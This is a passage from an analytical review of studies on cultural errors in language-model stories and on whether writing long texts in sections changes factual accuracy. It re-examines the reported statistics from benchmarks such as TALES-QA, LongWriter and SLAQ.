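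A story could also break a social rule. For example, a Xichangana reader explained that wearing a hat to a hospital appointment is disrespectful. Other Xichangana stories were in fluent Portuguese but used the wrong register, with so many gerunds that they sounded Brazilian. Some stories had forced insertions, which are correct details that do not fit the story, such as a lone Kikuyu name among markers from other cultures. Readers also found stereotypes, as well as images that contradicted the text.

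A fact-checker can't catch the eighth problem, omission, because it adds no false claim to the text. An AmaXhosa reader called one text "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". The differences between communities suggest that omission matters. The middle two columns below are calculated from the study's totals, assuming that every reader annotated every story for their community.

| Community | Connected text markers per reader and story | Text markers not connected | Mean story score (0 to 100) |
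|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 13.3 | 4% | 76.2 |
| Luo | 10.2 | 11% | 65.6 |
| AmaXhosa | 9.8 | 21% | 62.8 |
| Hausa | 14.0 | 15% | 57.4 |
| Xichangana | 6.8 | 28% | 24.5 |

Even in the Xichangana stories, readers considered 72% of the text markers connected, but they gave the stories an average score of only 24.5. They also found the fewest connected details, and one reader said they had found no markers in a story. But the number of connected details doesn't determine the score, since Hausa readers marked the most and gave the second-lowest scores.

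Ochieng and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank cultures by how difficult they are for models. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the others in English, and the Xichangana readers agreed with one another less than the other groups did. Each community had between two and six readers, so individual taste also greatly affects the scores.

Language models could not reliably replace the readers as judges. Five models scored the same stories, and their scores for the Luo stories correlated closely with the readers' (0.82 to 0.89). But they scored the Xichangana stories about 35 to 45 points higher than the readers did, so an automatic check would have passed the stories that readers liked least.

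Newer models make similar mistakes in longer stories. Adeeba and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 for 2,000-word Urdu stories set in Pakistan. A native speaker annotated all 93 stories, and four others checked 60 of them. Most of the errors were in grammar and spelling, but the models also repeatedly misused kinship terms. Urdu has different words for a mother's mother and a father's mother, and for a brother's son and a sister's son. One story used the word for a father's mother during a visit to the mother's family, and in another a wife addressed her husband as "son".

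In other errors, Western customs and objects replaced Pakistani ones. A rickshaw driver mentioned a "gas station", where Pakistanis say "petrol pump", and a Muslim character was cremated instead of buried. A village bedroom had yellow wallpaper, which rural Pakistani homes rarely have. But the wallpaper may have come from the prompt. Some of the titles the researchers supplied were translations of English classics, and this detail looks like a response to Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *The Yellow Wallpaper*.

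Adeeba and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 proofread 15 of the stories. Its corrections matched about 90% of the language errors the annotators had marked, but it left the cremation and the gas station unchanged. They conclude that proofreading sentence by sentence can't supply the missing cultural knowledge. The test doesn't show this, because they told GPT-5.5 to correct only grammar, spelling, spacing and meaningless sentences, and not to rewrite. It might have caught the cremation if they had asked it to look for cultural errors.

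### What residents consider important

People also ask models for factual accounts of a culture. For *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) collected 1,471 questions in 23 languages on subjects such as local traditions and laws. Native speakers of five languages then rated long answers by the best models of the time. They were twice as likely to give higher ratings to answers to questions without a cultural element. Both omissions and factual errors were strongly associated with low ratings. The comparison is imperfect because the non-cultural questions leaned towards science and most were translated from English.

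A text can also get the facts right but emphasise the wrong things. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what people in nine countries consider important about their culture with what models write about it. The countries were Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

For the residents' view, they had a language model sort answers to an open survey question into 11 facets, such as cuisine, architecture, customs and sports, and calculated each facet's share of the labels for each country. On average, architecture and physical spaces made up 45% and customs 14%. For the models' view, they collected 425 answers about each country from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, recorded which facets each answer mentioned, and calculated shares in the same way.

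GPT-4o's and Claude's shares matched the residents' less well for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini's showed no such trend. The comparison covers only nine countries, so these results are suggestive at best.

The most striking result concerns the models' errors. For each country and facet, the error is

e = model's share − residents' share.

The errors of any two of the three models had a correlation of about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues take this as evidence that all three acquired the same cultural bias in training, and suggest that the models' texts present cultures as a tourist would see them.

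A simpler explanation is that the models all list nearly everything. By the researchers' own account, model answers covered the facets about equally, like an encyclopedia. Subtracting the same uneven residents' shares from two nearly even sets of model shares gives two nearly identical sets of errors. Take the average residents' shares, whose variance across the 11 facets is about 145 squared percentage points. Suppose two unrelated models each stray from an even split by about 2 points at random. The expected correlation between their errors is then

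145 / (145 + 2²) ≈ 0.97.

The high correlation could therefore arise even if the models don't share any particular misconception about Japan or Mexico. The residents' answers don't clearly support the comparison with tourists either, since residents most often named buildings and places.

The length of the answers probably contributes to the evenness. One Brazilian survey answer was the single word "accents", which counts towards one facet. A model's answer of several paragraphs can mention all 11 facets, and the method counts each one once, however briefly the answer treats it. The study still shows that models give broad overviews, while residents name a few things that matter to them. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader asked for.

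### Whether cultural errors grow with length

Bhagat and colleagues asked for about 1,000 words every time, so their study can't show whether cultural errors become more frequent in longer texts. The stories' actual lengths seem to have varied, but largely between models, which also differ in how much information they have about India. The Urdu stories have the same limitation. DeepSeek and Qwen were both asked for 2,000 words, but DeepSeek's stories averaged 1,934 and Qwen's 1,382.

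No published study seems to have varied length while measuring cultural errors. The closest evidence on stories is about consistency, such as whether a character's age changes between chapters. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of consistency errors grows roughly linearly with length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows how closely the number of errors follows length, not how fast it rises. Linear growth can occur even if the number of errors per unit of length stays constant. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a method for keeping long stories consistent, found that this rate did not rise steadily as stories got longer.

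*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) tested 11 open models in 30 languages and found no overall correlation between the length of an answer and its hallucination rate, though the rate rose more with length in smaller models. The questions tested general knowledge, so the result may not apply to customs and kinship.

If the rate of cultural errors stayed at Gemini's level in the Indian study, a 5,000-word story with proportionally more culturally specific items would misrepresent about 20 of them, instead of the 4 in the study's shorter stories. The rate could rise if a model starts with famous festivals and dishes and then has to add less familiar ones, as GPT-4o seems to have done with facts in biographies. But running out of knowledge is a less obvious explanation here, because the models could often answer direct questions about customs that the stories had got wrong.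 The rate could also fall, because a story, unlike a biography, can continue for pages with dialogue that contains nothing specific to the culture.

To settle this, researchers would need to ask the same model for stories about the same towns at several lengths, and have the same annotators count both the culturally specific items and the errors. If they counted only the errors, whichever length produced the vaguest stories would seem more accurate than it was.

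## Why models misstate cultural facts they can recall

One of the Indian stories that Bhagat and colleagues collected places the statue of Paona Brajabashi at the Polo Ground, but an annotator objected that it is at the Khongjom War Memorial. The model may never have learned the statue's location, or it may have learned it and failed to use it in the story. In the first case the model needs an outside source, while in the second a change in method, such as listing the relevant facts before drafting, might be enough.

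### Questions made from story errors

To separate the two explanations, Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotated errors into a set of questions called TALES-QA. A GPT model received each story with the marked passage, the error's category and the annotator's reason, and wrote one question that made sense without the story. (The paper identifies the model as GPT-4.1 in its main text but GPT-4o in its appendix.) In the example the researchers gave the model, a character offers roses to the goddess Kali, and the annotator explains that people traditionally offer hibiscus. The resulting question is which flower people traditionally offer to Kali.

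Sixty-one people then checked that each question was valid, had a single answer, was about culture and came with the right answer. They rewrote or dropped questions that failed. This left 568 questions in English and 1,115 in 13 Indic languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Marathi.

The six models that had written the stories answered every question five times. The table gives their average accuracy on all the questions and on those made from their own errors.

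| Model | English, all | English, own errors | Indic, all | Indic, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| Average | 76.9% | 76.3% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

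On average, models score almost the same on questions about their own errors as on questions about other models' errors. If ignorance caused most of the errors, a model should do much worse on questions about its own. Gemini's score in English is eight points lower on its own errors, but Bhagat and colleagues suggest that the questions based on those errors were harder.

Models could answer about three quarters of the English questions about their own errors, so most of those errors don't seem to come from missing knowledge. In the Indic languages, they failed on about 40% of such questions, and Aya failed on nearly two thirds. Missing knowledge could explain a large share of the errors there. The English and Indic questions came from different stories, so the 17-point gap reflects differences in facts as well as language.

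TALES-QA contains only points that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rate of a quarter in English doesn't apply to cultural details in general. The share of misrepresented details in the stories themselves was much lower.

### Are the questions easier than writing?

Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, because about 43% of the English questions and 28% of the Indic ones are multiple-choice or true-or-false. If a is a model's accuracy and g is the score it would get by guessing alone, the share of answers it knows is roughly

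k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

If multiple-choice questions have three options and guesses at open questions always fail, g is about 17% in English and 12% in the Indic languages. The models would then know the correct answers for about 72% of their own errors in English and 54% in the Indic languages. Guessing therefore makes the models look somewhat more knowledgeable than they are, but it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

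A question can also contain a hint that the model never gets while writing. One example is a question about which of three Odia dishes (dalma, pakhala or chhena poda) people typically don't serve at wedding feasts. Its wording reveals that one of the dishes is out of place, which a request for a wedding story would not do. Another question is which of two sentences about kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, is a cliché. This tests agreement with the annotator's taste more than knowledge of kolam.

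The selection of questions probably raised the scores too. The question writer was instructed that the answer "should make sense according to your knowledge", which may have discouraged questions about facts that GPT models don't know. About four in ten annotations produced no question in the final set. Those annotations probably include many about customs that vary from village to village, since these rarely have a single right answer. When two people checked the same question, they agreed only 68.5% of the time on whether it had one possible answer.

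TALES-QA shows that models can often produce the right fact, but it doesn't show that storytelling makes them more likely to get it wrong, because it tests them only on facts they got wrong in stories. Suppose a model writes "hibiscus" 80% of the time when a story reaches the offering to Kali, and "roses" the other 20%. The annotators mark only the stories with roses. If the researchers then ask about the flower, the model will answer correctly about 80% of the time, even if it is no more accurate on questions than in stories. To test whether storytelling causes errors, researchers would need to have the model rewrite the same passage several times and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on the question.

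### Recognising an answer and producing one

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* how much the answer format can matter. They used community sources to write 296 questions about the Igbo of Nigeria, on subjects such as kinship, burial and proverbs. Eight models answered them as multiple choice. For 59 questions, the models also had to explain the answer in two to four sentences, and a native-speaking linguist graded the explanations.

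GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2% and 26.0%. Many answers may have been easy to guess from the options. For example, someone who knows nothing about the Igbo could probably reject one wrong option for a proverb about sharing within the family, which was that people must divide resources into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism".

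Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned Igbo culture in any language. The explanations support this better than the multiple-choice scores do, but one person graded them all. That person gave each answer the same score for accuracy as for richness of detail, so the two scores may reflect a single overall impression. Gemini's results also don't fit the conclusion well. Its accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 when the instructions and question were in English to 0.78 when both were in Igbo, so it must have had some knowledge that it didn't show when prompted in English.

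In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested how well 18 open models, with up to about 34 billion parameters, recall single names. The test covered 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten mythologies.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A classifier identifies the mythology from the model's internal activity as it reads the name and role | 79% |
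| The model picks the right name from ten options | 67% |
| The model produces the name | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to turn stored knowledge into words. The classifier's score is weak evidence for this because the model has already received the name, and a program using only spelling identified 60% of the mythologies. Spelling could also help with the ten options. Each option fills the same role in a different mythology, so a model can pick Mielikki as the Finnish forest spirit because the name looks Finnish, but producing the name requires recalling who the forest spirit is.

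The wrong answers also look more like guesses than like cases where the model gave a more famous name instead of one it knew. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers started with the same word only 1.1% of the time, whereas a more famous name would presumably have recurred.

Changing the language of the question gives better evidence that models hold facts they don't produce. Models recalled Greek names more often in English than in Greek, by 24 points, but recalled Finnish and Chinese names more often in those names' own languages, by six to seven points. Counting a name as recalled if any answer in either language was right raised the total by eight points over the better single language. Extra English wordings alone did not explain the gain. The combined total measures what models can recall, but asking in two languages doesn't readily fix the errors, because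 a writer who gets ten different answers still has to know which is right.

### Where the knowledge is missing

A model can't recall a custom that its training text never described, and less is written about small communities. The Indian stories fit this pattern, with more cultural and factual errors in smaller towns. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) reports a similar gap within Bengali. All the models it tested did better on non-cultural terms than on cultural ones, both when answering questions and when filling in a hidden word. They still did fairly well on food and religion, which are probably the best-documented parts of the culture. Encyclopedias often can't fill such gaps, because Wikipedia also has little content in languages with little text online.

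Error rates across languages are an uncertain measure of missing knowledge, because studies conflict on whether these rates depend on how much text exists in a language. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages, compared them with Wikipedia, and found that hallucination rates differed between high- and low-resource languages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* found no relation between a language's hallucination rate and the size of its Wikipedia or its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8% of tokens, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%.

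These rates are estimates, because a trained detector flagged the false passages and the researchers then corrected for its mistakes. If the detector flags H of N tokens, and has precision P and recall R, the estimated rate is

rate = (P × H) / (R × N).

If a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, 60% of its flags are right, and it finds 75% of all hallucinated tokens, the estimated share of hallucinated tokens is (0.6 × 1,000) / (0.75 × 10,000) = 8%.

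The correction works only if P and R are right for each language. The researchers had human labels for five languages, which did not include Sindhi or Hebrew. For the other 25, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted into its own answers. They drew the questions from longer, well-edited articles in each language's Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions covered subjects that Sindhi editors had documented well, rather than the full range a Sindhi speaker might ask about. A low rate on such questions is weak evidence of how models handle local customs that no article describes.

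In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had at least one flagged token in 19% of Icelandic answers, against 3% of English ones. The models were given the relevant Wikipedia article, so missing knowledge can't easily explain the difference. They may read or write Icelandic less well, or the detector may raise more false alarms in it. Story errors in low-resource languages could likewise come from weak language skills as well as from missing facts.

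### The pull towards the best-known version

When a model doesn't know something, it tends to fill the gap with something common in its training text. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced this in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same with sentences about clothing.

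They then searched the training text for documents that mentioned both the item and the culture. If an item was linked to one culture far more strongly than to the others, they counted the connection as memorised. By this measure, the model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. Cultures with more documents tended to have more memorised items.

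Most answers were generic. Items such as jeans, shirts, chicken and rice, which came up for more than half of the cultures, made up 91% of the clothing answers and 79% of the food answers. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a neighbour from almost anywhere may well be wearing jeans. More worrying is that the model borrowed from other cultures more often than it used items it had memorised for the right one:

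| | Memorised for this culture | Borrowed from another culture |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.1% | 11% |
| Clothing | 0.8% | 4% |

The model mostly took items from cultures with many documents and attributed them to cultures with few. For example, it had memorised "kimono" for Japan but also generated it for Korea. Many of the documents that mentioned kimonos and both countries were about fashion, art and weddings, which may be how the model came to connect kimonos with Korea.

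A model can write the wrong cultural term even if it can recall the right one. Suppose that, after "My neighbor is Korean and is probably wearing a", a model gives "shirt" a probability of 50%, "kimono" 8% and "hanbok", the Korean garment, 7%. If the story calls for traditional dress, "shirt" is ruled out, and the model writes "kimono" slightly more often than "hanbok". A direct question about the name of traditional Korean dress might still raise "hanbok" to 95%, because the question closely resembles sentences that define the word. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could answer the question correctly and still write "kimono" in the story.

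The result often seems plausible to outsiders because the borrowed detail is real. One of the Indian stories put Bisi Bele Bath on a menu of Andhra dishes, although the dish comes from neighbouring Karnataka. In the mythology test, when models picked the wrong name for a Roman god, they chose the Greek counterpart 49% of the time, compared with the 11% expected if their errors had been spread evenly.

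### Steering, retrieval and gathering facts first

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, tried to counter this pull by changing a model's internal activity while it writes. They started with 4,334 statements about 22 countries and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into features people can often interpret. One feature responds to olives and olive oil and is active in statements about Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

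Averaging the features over a country's statements gives that country a profile. Subtracting the average profile of the other countries leaves what is distinctive about it. The researchers converted this difference into a vector v and added it to the model's internal state h at every layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push.

When the prompt named no country, Gemma 2 9B's unsteered texts were closest to the US or UK profile 60% of the time. Khanuja and colleagues then compared steered texts with texts from prompts that included "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models judged which text better reflected the culture. Texts made with steering alone won 48% of the comparisons and lost 24%. Texts made with both steering and the country prompt won 55%. Steering alone also produced rarer cultural details, winning 53% of those comparisons and losing 17%.

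The effect varied by country. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on cultural fit and lost three. For Egypt, it won five and lost 11, but steering combined with the country's name won 13 and lost five. The comparison also somewhat favours steering, because the researchers chose α for each country partly by whether the steered texts scored higher than the ordinary ones, and because "I am from Thailand" is a weak way to ask for local detail.

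These results show that the texts had more local detail, but not that they were more accurate. The judges rated how well a text suited the culture and how unusual its details were, but nobody checked whether those details were true, so an invented dish could count as a rare one. In the Igbo study, an automated judge's scores closely matched the linguist's for language quality but were far too high for cultural accuracy. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that models often have rare cultural knowledge and need help to bring it out. That may be right, but the results would support it only if the rare details were correct.

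Retrieval can supply facts that the model never learned. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) compared ordinary models with models that could search the web or a purpose-built knowledge base. Web search improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions about norms, objects and institutions, but it also increased the risk of stereotyped judgements. It did not improve human ratings of how familiar the models seemed with a culture, so there is no sign that it made open-ended writing better. The knowledge base helped less, because it covered too little and the system often failed to find the right entry. It is unclear whether local-language sources would work better.

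Models can be given cultural facts before they draft, which is closer to how a careful human writer works. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) had language models produce a network of statements about daily life in several countries, then supplied it to models writing stories. For stories in the local language, Llama's score for cultural relevance rose from 4.7 to 6.3 for Indonesia, and Qwen's rose from 7.7 to 8.5 for China. For Egypt, Gemma gained 0.7 points, but Llama didn't improve and Qwen's score fell slightly. These scores don't measure accuracy, and because the statements came from language models, a false one could end up in the story unless someone from the culture checked the list first.

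### Writing about a culture in parts

None of these studies compares a text about a culture written in one pass with the same text written in parts, so they can't show whether writing in parts reduces cultural errors. In the closest test, *MMA-ASIA* (2025) split multi-step cultural questions into smaller ones about single facts, and the model answered these before returning to the original question. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 35.3% of its initial errors this way, though a second attempt alone might have corrected some of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking could answer all the smaller questions for only 29.2% of the problems, so missing knowledge limited it more.

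When a story is divided into parts, a model given a prompt for 500 words about the wedding is still writing a scene, not answering questions about who wears which jewellery or when the guests eat. The model might do better if it first wrote such questions for each scene and answered them, but it could do the same before writing the whole story in one pass.

A useful experiment would therefore compare stories written in one pass with stories written in parts, each with and without a list of answers prepared beforehand. All four versions of a story would need the same setting and total length, and annotators from the place where it is set would have to count correct local details as well as errors. If the list helped equally in both formats, the benefit would come from preparing the facts rather than from dividing the text.

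## Does dividing the text reduce errors by itself?

Writing a text in parts usually changes other things that can affect the error rate. The text tends to get longer, each part may have its own evidence, and another model call may merge or correct the results. To isolate the effect of division, a comparison has to keep the total length, the facts covered and the evidence the same.

### What each part can see

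*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced AgentWrite, a procedure that writes a long text in two steps. First, the model turns the user's request into a plan that gives each paragraph's main point and word count on its own line. The prompt sets the length of each paragraph at 200 to 1,000 words, so most of them are really short sections. Then a program calls the model once for each line. Each prompt contains the original request, the whole plan, everything written so far and the line to write next. The model returns only the new part, and the program joins the parts in order.

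A 1,000-word biography of Marta Ilves, the invented botanist, might have five parts of 200 words each, on her childhood, studies, work at the garden, research on mosses and reputation. When the model writes the last part, its prompt includes the previous 800 words, so it has about as much of its own text to take into account as it would if it wrote the biography in one pass.

Bai and colleagues also tested a parallel version, in which the model writes all the parts at the same time, each without access to the text of the others.

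When the text is a summary of a long document, a program can divide the document instead. The model summarises each chunk separately and then merges the partial summaries.

| Design | Model's own earlier text in the prompt | Source document in the prompt | How the final text comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWrite, in order | all earlier parts | none | program joins the parts |
| AgentWrite, parallel | none | none | program joins the parts |
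| Chunk and merge | none for the chunks, partial summaries for the merge | one chunk at a time | model rewrites the partial summaries as one |

If a growing load of text causes errors, the parallel version should therefore help more than the ordered one.

### Longer texts

AgentWrite clearly increased length. Bai and colleagues asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, and none wrote much more than 2,000 words in one pass. With AgentWrite, GPT-4o reached about 20,000.

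The length limit seems to have come from training. The researchers trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on three sets of example answers, capped at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. The models could then write up to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Next, the researchers used AgentWrite to produce 6,000 long examples and trained two open models on them. These models wrote between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single pass, so a model doesn't need to divide a text to make it long.

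*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the length of a model's output varies when it receives the same request several times. The table shows results from a request for 100 sections. The paper's accuracy scores imply a target of about 20,000 words.

| Model | Mean length (words) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 326 |
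| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 41 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 2,866 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 | about 2,200 |

Some models stopped after a few sections and added a closing remark to the user. Others skipped ahead, in one case from chapter 10 to chapter 40. GLoBo, He and colleagues' remedy, works within a single pass by changing the probabilities of certain tokens. It prevents the model from ending the text before the last section, and it makes the next heading much more likely once a section has reached its target length. (The abstract describes the gain as 148% over the base model, but that figure matches the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B alone, the text was 35 times as long.)

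The study doesn't show whether the longer texts were accurate. A language model rated the stories, and its average rating was 86.7% for both Qwen2.5-7B's stories of a few hundred words and the much longer GLoBo texts. But the rating model had no evidence to check the stories against, and stories contain few facts to check. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their length limits are a poor guide to how much newer models can write in one pass.

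### Accuracy ratings and unequal lengths

Bai and colleagues did collect ratings of accuracy. GPT-4o scored 120 texts from 1 to 5, and the paper reports the averages on a scale of 0 to 100:

| How GPT-4o wrote the texts | Accuracy rating | Points lost over 120 texts |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 97.9 | 10 |
| AgentWrite, in order | 98.1 | 9 |
| AgentWrite, parallel | 95.6 | 21 |

The totals in the last column are reconstructed from the published averages. If a rating of 1 becomes 0 and a rating of 5 becomes 100, each lost point lowers the average by 25/120, or about 0.21, and the totals match the published averages exactly. Writing in order therefore beat writing in one pass by one rating point on one text.

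The parallel version lost 12 more points than the ordered one. All of that difference comes from 58 texts, because the researchers used AgentWrite only for requests of at least 2,000 words and kept the one-pass answers for the rest. This larger gap goes against the idea that isolating the parts protects accuracy. But GPT-4o was rating its own writing without looking anything up. It may have marked down the parallel texts for contradictions between their parts, which it could detect without identifying which part was right.

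The ratings are also too coarse to detect the effects that matter here. Nearly every text got full marks, and a judge working from memory could easily give a 5 both to a text with 5% of its facts wrong and to one with 8%. The texts also differed in length. When asked for more than 4,000 words (8,000 on average), GPT-4o wrote about 1,550 in one pass. AgentWrite came much closer to the requested length, so it had to supply far more detail. If the ratings were reliable, getting the same score at several times the length would count in AgentWrite's favour.

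One control in the paper tested planning without division. The researchers trained a model to write the plan and then the whole text in the same output. Its quality rating was 81.8, compared with 82.3 for the model trained without plans. An outline alone therefore did not improve general quality, although the rating covers much besides accuracy.

In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison because they gave both formats the same material. They took 50 research papers, averaging about 4,750 words each, and had a language model summarise each section in four or five sentences. Nine models then rewrote the papers from these summaries, either in one pass or section by section with the earlier sections in the prompt. In both cases, the models also received the target length and materials such as references and experimental results.

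The overall score is the average of three scores, for following the plan, avoiding repetition and reaching the requested length. The length score is the percentage of the requested length that the model wrote, capped at 100. The last column below averages only the plan and repetition scores.

| Model | Length, one pass / parts | Following the plan | Overall | Overall without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
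| GPT-4o | 21 / 93 | 82 / 87 | 61 / 82 | 82 / 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 / 98 | 84 / 88 | 60 / 86 | 62 / 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 / 97 | 86 / 86 | 63 / 81 | 68 / 73 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 18 / 75 | 75 / 81 | 56 / 72 | 75 / 71.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that writing by section is much better, but for GPT-4o the whole advantage comes from length. Without the effect of length, its one-pass text scores higher. The same reversal occurs for five of the nine models. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B still do better when writing in parts, mainly because their one-pass texts were very repetitive.

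None of these scores measures factual accuracy. The score for following the plan is the closest to a measure of faithfulness, and it improved by zero to six points when the models wrote in parts. That gain may be an effect of length, because a paper a fifth as long as requested has less room to cover each point in its plan. A request for about 1,000 words would be a better test, since most of these models can write that much whether they write in parts or all at once.

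### Five facts together or one at a time

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* provides the best evidence that dividing the text can by itself reduce errors. It found that models did worse when one prompt asked for several facts. Its test set, SLAQ, sets the facts in advance, so a model can't improve its score by choosing easier ones or writing less about each topic.

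The researchers selected 600 English Wikipedia articles in 15 categories, from algebra to theology. Half were popular and half obscure, by page views. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five factual questions about each article, along with a longer request that listed all five. For the Punic Wars, the longer request asked when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. The researchers checked all 3,600 items by hand and found errors in 77.

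Sixteen open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the questions both separately and jointly. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked their answers against the reference answers. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the separate answers and 94.8% of the joint ones.

Fourteen of the 16 models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. The exceptions were the two smallest, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 1B, which did badly in both formats. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right either way.

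For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts had the same verdict, usually "wrong", whether they were asked for separately or in a joint answer. Most of the remaining quarter or so were right only when asked for separately, but some were right only in the joint answer, which reduced the net gain. For example, if 17 facts in 100 were right only separately and 8 only in the joint answer, asking separately would raise accuracy by nine points.

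#### Were the later questions harder?

In the joint answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The paper attributes this to a growing load, but the later questions may also have been harder. A model that writes five questions about an article could well begin with the basics and move on to details. The way to check is to subtract, for each position:

loss at position k = accuracy alone on question k − accuracy in the joint answer on question k

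The paper reports accuracy by position only for the joint answers. The table shows how two hypothetical sets of results for separate answers would lead to opposite conclusions.

| | Question 1 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint answer (SLAQ) | 51.3% | 30.1% |
| Alone, if all questions are equally hard | 55% | 55% |
| Loss from asking together | 3.7 points | 24.9 points |
| Alone, if later questions are harder | 55% | 34% |
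| Loss from asking together | 3.7 points | 3.9 points |

The overall results suggest that accuracy declines at least partly because the later questions are harder. The models reached 51.3% accuracy on the first question even in the joint format, so if the later questions were as easy, accuracy on separate questions should average at least that much. But most models scored no more than about 50% on separate questions. This reasoning assumes that the joint prompt didn't make the first question easier, for instance by giving more context about the topic. Shuffling the questions would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of position.

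Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing answers rather than false statements. The judge had instructions to mark a fact as wrong if the joint answer didn't address it, so a small model that stops after three of five questions gets two wrong without inventing anything. Missing answers would also be most common at the end.

#### Runs of right and wrong answers

Right and wrong answers came in runs, which the paper interprets as momentum, with errors leading to more errors. But the 600 topics include both famous and obscure ones, and such a mix produces runs by itself, as in the invented biographies earlier. Suppose that a model gets 60% of the facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, with every answer independent of the others. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly one of the easy ones:

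(0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵) / (0.6⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 60%

| Answers just before | Next answer right (SLAQ) | Next answer right (invented case) |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four right | 57% | 60% |
| One right | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong | 24% | about 25% |

The invented case has no momentum, yet it comes close to every figure. The runs are therefore not evidence that errors carry over, though they don't rule it out.

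The researchers also switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to find which ones mattered for each answer, using 240 facts. When a model had answered correctly in both formats, the two sets of important components overlapped somewhat more (0.316 on a scale of 0 to 1) than when only one answer was correct (0.272). A wrong answer may depend on different components from a correct one whatever the format, so the lower overlap doesn't show that the joint format disrupts recall.

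#### From questions to sections

SLAQ still shows that most of these small models recalled more of the same facts when they answered one question at a time. Some of that gain may come from the instructions, which specified a single sentence in one format and a longer answer in the other. The result also may not apply to writing in parts, because each separate prompt in SLAQ covers one fact, whereas a 200-word section of a biography contains about two dozen. If accuracy falls within the first five facts, it will fall within every section too. To get the full benefit, a writer would have to request the facts one at a time and then turn them into prose, which is closer to preparing notes than to dividing the text.

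### Summarising a document in chunks

Yang and colleagues tested whether dividing a source document keeps the model's summary closer to it, using Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens. A method called BooookScore split each article into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B summarised each chunk, then merged the summaries step by step. The table compares the result with an ordinary summary and with three methods that don't divide the text. The scores again measure how well the source supports each fifth of the summary.

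| Method | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one pass | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.3 |
| Chunk and merge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
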